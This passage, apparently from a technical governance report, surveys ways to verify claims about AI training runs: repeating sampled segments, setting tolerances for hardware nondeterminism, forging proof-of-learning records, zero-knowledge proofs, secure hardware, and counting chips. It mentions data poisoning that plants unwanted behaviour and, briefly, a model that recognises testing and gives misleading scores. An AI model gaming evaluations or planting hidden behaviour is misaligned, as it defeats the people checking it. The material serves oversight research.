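The agreement is good for such small samples. The 49% came from an image classifier, where 22 of 45 false records passed. In 21 of those 22 cases, none of the ten segments chosen for repetition was false. Repeating 29 segments instead of ten would catch at least 95% of records that have a tenth of the training missing.

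SciCheck also includes a check that needs no checkpoints. The verifier trains a reference model and compares statistics about its gradients with those the other scientist reports. This check exposed some kinds of tampering that affect every step, but it was nearly useless against records of training that never happened. It rated such a record as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once. Most of that went to the reference run, while the ten repeats took less than 1.5 seconds. A regulator would probably do better to use that computation for more repeats, though it would still need some honest runs to set the tolerance.

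The formula holds only if the developer cannot predict the verifier's choices. In SciCheck's design, the developer therefore publishes commitments to its checkpoints first, and the verifier's selection uses a random number generated afterwards. The formula gives no guarantee for Jia and colleagues' original rule, which was to repeat the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because the developer can predict which ones those are.

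Random selection is harder to combine with saving storage. SciCheck lets the scientist delete unselected checkpoints after each pass through the data, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the scientist then learns some of the selections during training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a separate random draw for each segment, so that the scientist can't use early selections to predict later ones.

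The verifier also has to confirm that the segments form one continuous run ending in the released model. It can do this with little computation by checking that the fingerprint at the end of each segment matches the one at the start of the next. Without this check, the repeats could all succeed without providing any evidence about the model people use.

### Why small changes matter

A 3% chance of detecting a change to one segment in 10,000 may be too low, because even a change that small might do harm. Research from 2025 found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents, written to plant some unwanted behaviour, can affect models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more data, so these documents make up a smaller share of the run. If the data grow tenfold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the verifier needs about ten times as many checks for the same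 chance of finding them. One altered segment may not always be enough to do damage, but a regulator cannot assume that a small share of the training has a small effect.

Repeating segments of a training run exposes poisoned documents only if the developer left them out of the declared data. If the developer included them, an accurate repeat will match the original run, and someone has to find the documents by examining the data.

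In SciCheck's experiments, where the runs were short, ten repeats would have caught a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Ordinary performance tests may not reveal a targeted change either. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered the training of an image classifier to change its answers on ten chosen examples. All ten changes succeeded, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

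Penalties can make up for some of this. OVIG is a system for customers who pay another company to train a model. That company puts down a deposit and loses money if any check fails. In one worked example, the necessary deposit was about $2,400 if the verifiers checked 1% of the run and about $490 if they checked 5%. This system suits a contractor who might cheat to save on computing costs, but a developer with a dangerous capability to hide might consider any realistic fine worth the risk.

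### Why honest repeats differ

Honest repeats give slightly different weights because computers store the numbers used in training in rounded form, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

*(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1*

*65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0*

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. The format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Rounding can also produce different results on different chips. When the researchers ran the same short multiplication on two NVIDIA chips, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020.

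Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trace the differences between types of chip to three causes. The first is rounding. The second is that chips have different numbers of processing units, so they divide up a large multiplication differently. The third is that they take different amounts of time to fetch numbers from memory, which affects what they add first. Software can also change the order of addition, because two kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip) may add numbers in different orders even when they are mathematically equivalent.

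These differences build up because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 passes through its data, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. Repeating single steps from saved checkpoints produced a difference of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating a whole run is therefore almost useless as a test of honesty, but repeating short segments can still be informative.

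### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats, so that honest developers pass, and smaller than those that cheating would cause, so that false records fail. Jia and colleagues set it at about a hundredth of the average distance between two independently trained models, according to their plain-language account of the method, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021).

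SciCheck had both problems with its image classifier. It measures the error in a segment relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. Because the chips did not repeat the classifier's calculations exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. At 0.84, the declared weights could be wrong by most of the distance they had moved and still pass. The repeats wrongly rejected about 3% of honest classifier runs and accepted one record in which a selected segment was partly missing.

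More checks also mean more false alarms. If an honest segment fails only once in 1,000 repeats, the chance that an honest developer fails at least one of 300 checks is

*1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%*

OVIG offers a more careful way to set the tolerance:

1. Run a short stretch of honest training and repeat it on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.
2. Compute the gradient at the end of each stretch twice, once from the original weights and once from the repeated weights, using the same batch of data.
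3. Record how far apart the two gradients are for each weight, then find the percentiles of these differences.
4. Multiply the percentiles by three as a safety margin, and use the results as limits.

A declared segment passes only if its differences are within the limit at every percentile. Checking a set of percentiles makes it harder to miss a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide.

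Su and colleagues tried this on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. Limits set on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps, even without the safety margin. With the margin, they tried the limits on other data sets, parts of the model, input lengths and chips. The false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and was 1.1% at worst. With 300 independent checks, even the average rate gives an honest developer a 15% chance of failing at least once. A regulator should therefore repeat a failed segment on the developer's own type of chip before accusing anyone.

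The limits caught every shortcut the researchers tried, including skipping a tenth of each batch and computing at lower precision than declared. The researchers also tested a trainer who knew the limits and stayed just within them while trying to change particular answers. Such changes succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases without any check, depending on the model, and in none under OVIG's limits.

A tolerance based on the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, did much worse on long segments. For the language model Qwen3-4B, it let through no successful changes when the verifier repeated single steps, but 31% with segments of 400 steps and 100% with segments of 2,000. Honest runs drift more over longer segments, so the tolerance has to grow, and eventually it is large enough to let harmful changes through. OVIG, which uses a different measure, still stopped all of them at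 2,000 steps.

Long segments also greatly reduce the resources needed for checking. Su and colleagues calculated the overhead for a million-step run in which five verifiers each repeat 5% of the training. With 2,000-step segments, the system added 14.3% to the computation, and the stored evidence shrank from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But this example trained only 25 million of the model's four billion weights. The limits also rest on experiments and may not hold after a large change to the model, software or chips. A verifier of leading models would have to recalibrate the limits for almost every run.

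### Making the repeat exact

If the repeat matched the original run exactly, the auditor would not need to allow for small differences. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on small models by having the developer and the auditor compute at higher precision than the model needs, then round the result of each operation. Rounding removes most small differences, but a few remain when a result falls so close to the midpoint between two values that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs its rounding choices in the doubtful cases, and the auditor copies them when necessary.

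The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. For every pairing of three types of NVIDIA chip, the original run and the auditor's repeat produced identical weights. The auditor had to correct at most about 25 rounding choices per step, out of hundreds of millions of log entries.

An exact match also makes disputes easier to settle. The developer and the auditor each compute fingerprints of their checkpoints and search for the first one that differs, halving the range each time. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed segment, and can hold either party responsible for a false claim.

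The method requires a lot of extra computing time and storage for large models. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed logs for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a run on 27 trillion tokens would produce nearly a million terabytes of logs, and a larger model would need more per token. Most log entries are never useful, so better predictions of where chips' results will differ could greatly shrink the logs.

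Hawkeye avoids the logs by imitating the arithmetic of the developer's chip. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to NVIDIA chips and worked out from the results how each chip adds and rounds. In 16-bit multiplications, for example, chips of NVIDIA's Ampere generation add 16 products to the running total in two groups of eight, while the later Hopper generation adds all 16 at once. Using these rules, an ordinary processor reproduced every bit of the results in 100,000 randomly generated small multiplications. The developer does not have to change its training, and the verifier only needs to know which chip the developer used.

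Hawkeye is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that rate, repeating one of the 10,000 segments of the declared run would take about 90,000 years. Badash and colleagues say a version that runs on graphics chips could be faster, but for now Hawkeye is better suited to settling a dispute about a single multiplication. They have not yet combined these multiplications into a complete model or worked out other common operations, such as attention, in the same detail.

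### Reproducing a production run

Developers could instead make their training reproducible from the start. Citing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Badash and colleagues say that fixing the order of operations can remove differences caused by software. Disabling the hardware features that cause differences also works, but often slows the computation significantly. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a standard software setting for reproducible training reduced the drift in ResNet-20 by less than half and lowered its accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not reduce the drift in the larger ResNet-50.

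Even a modest slowdown can delay a leading model by weeks. If the declared run of just under four months took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, as in Srivastava and colleagues' prototype, it would finish 23 to 46 days later. Few companies would voluntarily accept that delay unless their competitors did too.

Su and colleagues consider exact repeats difficult to deploy in optimised training systems, where kernels, scheduling and number formats can vary from one type of chip to another. In a leading run, engineers also have to replace failed chips and may update the software, complications that were absent from Su and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who came back a year later would need the old software and enough of the old chips, set up in the same way.

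I think this objection shows that reproducibility needs planning, not that it is impossible. The verifier has to repeat only selected segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint, so the developer could record the software version and chip layout for each segment. But none of these experiments came close to the scale of a leading run or included reinforcement learning.

### The cost of a forged record

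Proof-of-learning depends on the premise that forging a record costs at least as much as training the model honestly. Jia and colleagues write it as

*E[cost of honest training] ≤ E[cost of forging]*

where *E* means the average. If forging were much cheaper, a valid-looking record would be poor evidence that the training took place. They argued that reconstructing a run backwards from the finished weights requires at least as much computation per step as training forwards, and the forgeries they tried gave no advantage.

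The premise did not hold up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that forged records could pass the published checks with a small fraction of the computation needed for training. All seven of the original researchers took part in this follow-up study.

Fang and colleagues also explained why a better version would be hard to prove secure. They showed that a tightest possible tolerance exists for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it without a good model of the numerical noise in training. It is also not known how to choose a small set of steps that, if valid, guarantee that all the others are valid. They found no practical way for someone who has the finished weights to find a genuine training path to them with less computation than the original developer used, but they could not rule one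 out, and the question is still open. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness against forgery as unsolved.

Later work has fixed some of the known weaknesses but has not provided a proof. Fang and colleagues themselves proposed a tolerance that adapts to each step, which stopped every forgery known at the time. Srivastava and colleagues report that the scheme by Choi and colleagues, which ties the random seed to the data, also resists several of these forgeries. But its memory test relies on models briefly overfitting to recent data, which may not always happen. SciCheck and OVIG both add commitments and random selection. OVIG's researchers tested it against a trainer who knew the rules, but SciCheck's researchers did not test theirs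 against forgeries designed to survive repetition.

Even if the premise were true, it would not be enough for a regulator. It was meant to deter people who want credit for training they did not pay for, but a developer hiding forbidden data may not care about the cost. Publishing dated commitments during the run would help only if the model did not already exist when the declared run began, and a regulator cannot tell from the run's record whether it did.

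## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

To repeat part of a training run, an auditor needs the developer's weights, data and code, which most developers want to keep private. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less. Producing one takes far more computation than the training it covers, so researchers have proved only the training of small models and single steps of larger ones. Secure hardware can support similar claims with much less computation, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chips.

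### How to prove a training step

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what its designers called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. In outline, a developer proves a training step like this:

1. Commit to the weights and the training data, using a type of commitment that the developer can later "open" at a chosen point to prove a single value.
2. Convert all the numbers to integers in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime and counting starts again at 0 after *p* − 1.
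3. Write every operation in the step as an equation between these integers, called a constraint.
4. Prove that the equations hold, using a method called sumcheck for matrix products and lookup tables for most other functions.
5. Prove that the output of each operation is the input of the next, through the forward pass, the gradients and the update to the weights.

To convert a decimal, the developer multiplies it by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 65,536, the number 0.75 becomes 49,152, and −0.75 becomes *p* − 49,152. A typical *p* is about 2^255, which is far larger than the scaled values.

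Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Sumcheck, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check such a sum without computing it. Suppose the developer multiplies the row (3, 5) by the column (2, 4) and claims that the result is 3×2 + 5×4 = 26. It draws a straight line through each pair of numbers:

*x(b) = 3 + 2b*  and  *w(b) = 2 + 2b*

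At *b* = 0 the lines give 3 and 2, and at *b* = 1 they give 5 and 4. Multiplying them gives

*g(b) = (3 + 2b)(2 + 2b) = 6 + 10b + 4b²*

so the claim is now that *g(0) + g(1) = 26*. The developer sends *g*, and the verifier confirms that 6 + 20 = 26. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and checks that *g(10)*, which is 506, equals *x(10) × w(10)*, or 23 × 22. The developer has to supply 23 and 22 by opening its commitments, so it cannot adjust them to fit.

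A developer that claimed 27 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks at random from about 2^255 numbers, the chance of landing on one of those points is negligible. Longer sums need more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms left, so 4,096 terms take only 12 rounds. The verifier can also check a whole matrix product at once by testing a random combination of its entries. In a zero-knowledge version, random masks hide the values that would otherwise reveal something about the weights or data.

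Some functions are awkward to write as sums and products, such as the exponentials in softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these, both parties use a public table that lists each allowed input with its correct output, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. It combines each pair into one number and shows that

*Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)*

where β is a random number from the verifier, the *sᵢ* are the pairs the developer used, the *tⱼ* are the pairs in the table, and *mⱼ* counts how often the developer used pair *j*. A wrong pair adds a term on the left with no match on the right, so the two sides will almost certainly differ. A single table for every possible softmax input would be enormous. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, therefore split each input into five pieces and use tables of 65,536 entries.

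### Why proving costs more than training

The best-known early system is Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). It lets a developer prove that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed data set, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove each training iteration of an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations would take more than 100 days. Verification took 130 milliseconds.

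Liao and colleagues, who later renamed their system VeriLoRA, could handle models with 3 to 13 billion weights because they proved only LoRA fine-tuning, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Proving one step, which used only one training example, took 122 to 249 seconds on a single A100 chip, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. The developer also needed 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the intermediate results, so the slowest model took over 13 minutes in total.

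*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) later reported worse results for VeriLoRA. On a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it without a proof for an input of 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long for 2,048 tokens. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so a rival's bias does not explain the higher figures. Even if proving took only a thousand times as long as training, proving every step of the declared run of 8×10^25 FLOP on the same 20,000 chips would take more than 300 years.

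Part of the reason is that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. A chip has to break each of those longer multiplications into many smaller ones. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, including activations and gradients. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

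The developer then has to commit to most of these values, which for many systems means adding up millions of points on an elliptic curve. LoRA saves some of this work because the original weights never change, so one commitment to them works for every step. Pretraining changes all the weights at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, roughly 130 seconds per billion weights, one commitment to 500 billion weights would take an A100 about 18 hours.

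Better software may not make proving much faster soon. Xia and colleagues made four changes to a system that proves a model's outputs, but proving time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because some changes slowed the system about as much as others sped it up. Specialised chips could do more, but only three of the 20 accelerator designs the team reviewed had been tried on neural networks.

Proofs of inference, or running a finished model, are improving faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list the company Attestable's figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100 chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it takes a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before.

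### What a full proof would establish

A proof of every training step would be stronger evidence than repeating a sample of segments, if it were feasible for developers to produce. A proof that started from random weights and ended with the released model would rule out undeclared data in between, so the verifier would have a complete list of the training data. A proof of fine-tuning establishes less, because it starts from a base model and doesn't show how the developer made that model.

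The list would still be private, but auditors could ask further questions about it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later request a calculation and receive the result with a proof that the developer did it correctly. A regulator could use this to search for exact copies of forbidden papers without seeing the rest of the data, though the search would miss paraphrases, as an ordinary search does.

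In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, tied to a list of data sources, licences and quotas. They report 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, but Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper, so the figure is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

Two problems would remain even if proofs took little computation. The first is that most systems prove an integer version of the training, whereas real chips use rounded decimals, so the proof concerns a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model. The second, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), is that these proofs hide the data and weights but not the training method, because the method is built into the public procedure for checking the proof. For many developers,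 the method is a more valuable secret than the data or weights.

### zkLLMPoT and proofs about a finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving something about the finished model instead. Their protocol has a commit-then-challenge order:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's average loss, and the range of results it will accept. The developer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a set of constraints.
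2. The developer sends a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them.
4. The developer runs the model on these texts and sends commitments to the result and to the intermediate values.
5. The developer proves each layer's computation, working backwards from the result to the input.
6. The auditor checks that the layers link up and that the values match the commitments. It accepts if everything matches and the result is within the range.

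The developer has to commit to a model before it sees the questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them or submit a different model that did well. The auditor learns the result but not the weights, although it needs to know the architecture.

Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds on one A100 for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the estimate is 41 to 59 seconds, and the auditor's check takes under half a second in every case. They added up times for separate operations on made-up numbers, interpolating some of the times, rather than timing a complete proof. The totals also leave out commitments. Committing to the 13-billion-weight model would take about half an hour, though the developer has to do this only once per model.

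A zkLLMPoT proof covers the committed weights, the auditor's texts and the result. It does not show how the developer trained the model, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million. It would still be valid if the developer had used more computation than it declared, or trained on files missing from its list. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of the model's safety or origin.

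They suggest that an auditor could use the loss on a particular text as a sign that the model had memorised it. The proof would make the loss figure trustworthy, but Zhang and colleagues' objection to membership inference would still apply. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also get a genuine but misleading score.

The protocol is better suited to confirming a developer's published test results or checking that an auditor and a regulator have examined the same model. Extending this to the model customers use would also require proofs of its outputs. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that even a valid proof of an output does not guarantee that a large model produced it.

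### Can random challenges make proofs affordable?

A developer doesn't have to prove every part of a training run if it cannot predict which parts the verifier will ask about. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* mentions two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that proved only randomly chosen parts of training. The chance of catching a false record depends on the number of random checks, as it does when an auditor repeats segments of training, so making each check smaller helps by letting the verifier run more of them.

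Suppose that proving a step takes a thousand times as much compute as running it, and that a run has a million steps. Proving 300 of them would take as much compute as 300,000 ordinary steps, or 30% of the run. If the developer has also committed to the inputs and outputs of each of the model's 100 layers, the verifier can challenge single layers, and 300 challenges would take only about 0.3% of the run's compute. But checking single layers can miss more. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 300 whole steps would catch the developer 95% of the time, while checking 300 single layers would do so only about 3% of the time if each false step has just one false layer.

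Sampling could also help a verifier confirm that a data centre is only running a finished model. If a proof takes a million times as much computation as producing one token, and the operator uses 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. A dishonest operator could then send out, on average, about a billion false tokens before a challenge caught one. At a few bytes per token, that is only a few gigabytes of data, which might seem tolerable.

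That estimate is too optimistic, because the model also produces intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them for later tokens. If these take up 30 kilobytes per token, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, as much as five checkpoints of a model with 500 billion weights. The proofs may also take more than a million times as much computation as the original work. If each proof has to cover 10,000 earlier tokens of context, the computation needed could rise by a factor of up to 10,000. The operator might avoid this increase by committing to the stored keys and values, so that each proof can start from them. Sampling therefore makes computationally demanding proofs much more practical, but the verifier would probably also have to limit how much data can leave the chips.

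*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes using random challenges to check pretraining. The developer would first publish commitments to the architecture, data and starting weights. During training, it would publish fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values for every layer at every step. The auditor's own device would also fingerprint the traffic between servers, so that the developer could not invent the whole record afterwards. Once the record was fixed, the auditor would reveal a random challenge. The developer would rerun the chosen step and prove that its values matched the fingerprints and that a random sample of the arithmetic was correct. Unlike earlier systems, this one would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed and would keep the architecture private.

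Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the developer would have to make its training exactly repeatable. They contrast this with an estimate in Baker and colleagues' report that proofs would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. This comparison overstates the savings, because the new estimate covers only the preparations during training, not producing the proofs.

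Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, so it excludes many current models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, is more cautious. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on random samples from records the developer has committed to in advance, but the verifier would examine the samples in rooms cut off from outside networks. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" in case they mature.

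### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its data encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change them. Through attestation, an outsider can find out what software is running inside:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the environment starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
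3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprint.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expected.

The signature identifies the software but doesn't show what the software does, so someone still has to read the code. To support a claim about training, the program must also fingerprint the files it reads and writes, and include those fingerprints in the signed statement. A chip could then attest that a particular script turned certain files into certain weights.

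This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip performs the computation only once, in almost the ordinary way. But it requires more trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the verifier has to rely on the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the way they manage the keys. An American regulator checking an American company might accept this, but the Chinese government would have good reason not to rely on keys held by NVIDIA.

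The developer usually also owns the building where the chips are, and physical attacks have extracted secrets from hardware of this kind. Enclosures that detect tampering would make an attack harder, but *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware in a well-resourced state's own data centre are probably not enough by themselves to rule out cheating by that state. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power consumption.

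So far, researchers have used these environments to audit fairly small models, as in the confidential testing by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The largest model that Xia and colleagues describe has 14 billion weights. During fine-tuning, the developer committed to the values passing between blocks of the network, and trusted hardware later reran a random sample of the blocks. This added an overhead of 11% to 36% to training across the models tested, compared with a factor of thousands for VeriLoRA at about the same size. At 14 billion weights, it also required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

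According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current protected environments are mostly unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, described a more modest use, in which an auditor tests a developer's model inside the protected environment with secret questions, and neither side has to show the other its questions or model. This could suit tests on biological weapons, where the questions themselves may be dangerous.

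### Chips designed for verification

Manufacturers could also build verification into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, keep a record and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the AI chip.

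The processors could exchange signed messages and add up their records. A developer could then prove, without revealing the exact figure, that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It could also prove that a given set of chips had never trained a model above some limit. The second proof is closer to the absence claim in the developer's statement than anything a zero-knowledge proof offers, but it covers only chips that have the device, and a great many existing chips lack it.

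Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that rival governments could inspect it instead of having to trust a single company. The governments would also need to monitor the supply chain, because a factory could build something that differs from the design.

The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, it might stop the chip from working unless the owner installed an approved update every three months. This would make cheating harder but also give great power to whoever approved the updates. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that would be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. Governments would probably agree more easily on a device that only verifies claims.

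Nobody has deployed these devices. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain. They expect early versions to compromise on security or the complexity of the rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a different approach, estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

For now, a verifier has to choose between methods that demand a lot of trust and methods that cost too much for a leading training run:

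| Method | What it shows | What the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled segments | The declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, within a tolerance | Its own computers, and that the developer could not predict the sample | About the cost of the segments repeated, and the verifier sees the weights and data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The committed data and method produced the committed weights | That the constraints are correct and the cryptography holds, which advances in codebreaking could change | About 1,000 to 11,000 times the plain step for LoRA |
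| zkLLMPoT | A committed model gets a stated result on the auditor's texts | The same as for a proof of every step | 131 seconds for 512 tokens at 13 billion weights, plus commitments |
| Random challenges during pretraining | Sampled steps match the committed record and the network traffic | The cryptography, the sampling and the device that records the traffic | An estimated 2% to 10% of training, plus the proofs; not yet built |
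| Trusted execution environment | A genuine chip ran the stated software | The manufacturer, its keys, the software and the chip's physical security | 11% to 36% extra in one fine-tuning system |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Claims about everything the equipped chips did | The open design, the supply chain and the enclosure | Unknown; not yet deployed |

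## Showing that no undeclared training took place

Repeated training segments, cryptographic proofs and attested chips mostly provide evidence about training the developer has declared. A verifier could check every step of the declared run of 8×10^25 FLOP, find no errors, and still not know whether the developer had trained a second model in another building. To test the claim "we ran no other training of that size", the verifier needs evidence about all the developer's chips.

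The main way to get that evidence is compute accounting, which has four steps:

1. Count the AI chips the developer controls.
2. Calculate how much computation they could have done in a given period.
3. Subtract the uses that the verifier has checked.
4. Treat the remainder as an upper limit on undeclared computation.

In symbols,

*undeclared computation ≤ capacity − verified uses*

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run, no such run took place on those chips in that period. The verifier can conclude this without searching for a hidden run.

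### How small the remainder has to be

Suppose a company has a million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8×10^6 seconds, the chips can do

*10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^27 FLOP*

If a verifier can account for 95% of the computation at a company with a million chips, the remaining 5% is about 1.6×10^26 FLOP, enough for a training run above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At a company with ten thousand chips, the same 5% is a hundred times smaller and far below the threshold. Inspectors therefore have to be much more precise at the largest companies, which are also the most likely to train the most capable models.

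To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP by the company with a million chips, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of its capacity over 90 days, or more than 99% over a year. The share rises because total capacity grows with the length of the period while the threshold stays the same. Shorter accounting periods would not solve this, because a training run can extend over several of them.

The developer in the earlier example, who declared a run of 8×10^25 FLOP, would be easier to check. That run used a third of the developer's 60,000 chips. To rule out another run of the same size, the verifier would have to account for just over half of the computation the other chips could have done in that time. But the developer's statement has no start date, so the verifier would also have to account for earlier periods unless the developer narrowed its claim.

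### Ruling out a run by proving the others

The idea of using declared runs to rule out undeclared ones goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a system with three parts. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to show how it produced those weights. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can assemble many of them in secret. Inspectors can then take snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. A snapshot that matches no record is a sign of undeclared training.

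The sample of chips can be fairly small. If a hidden run used 2% of a company's chips and left a snapshot on each, inspectors who picked 150 chips at random would find at least one snapshot 95% of the time.

This system works only if the chips save genuine snapshots, the records are hard to forge, and the inspectors know about nearly all the chips. Shavit relies on a version of proof-of-learning for the records, and nobody has yet made that method provably secure against forgery. The system also can't rule out any training run small enough to fit on chips the inspectors don't know about.

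### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards to get a reliable count of them, rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Satellite images may show a large new building but are unlikely to reveal whether it contains AI chips. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that new methods for training one model across several smaller sites also weaken the assumption that leading training runs need large, detectable clusters. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

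Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to count chips. Countries declare their data centres and keep a registry of the chips in them. Inspectors visit, count the chips and check the identification numbers of a random sample. They also install cameras and monitor the exits, so that nobody can move chips between visits. START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, included similar monitoring.

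Scher and Thiergart say that a chip registry could be ready within a year if governments wanted one badly enough. Finding the chips that companies had already bought would be the difficult part. There were millions of these when the report appeared, and Scher and Thiergart knew of nobody tracking them centrally.

Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would put an upper limit on its distance from that server. This would require fewer visits, but it depends on nobody extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years to develop.

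Even a small error in the chip count matters. If inspectors missed 1% of a million chips, those 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

### Subtracting the declared uses

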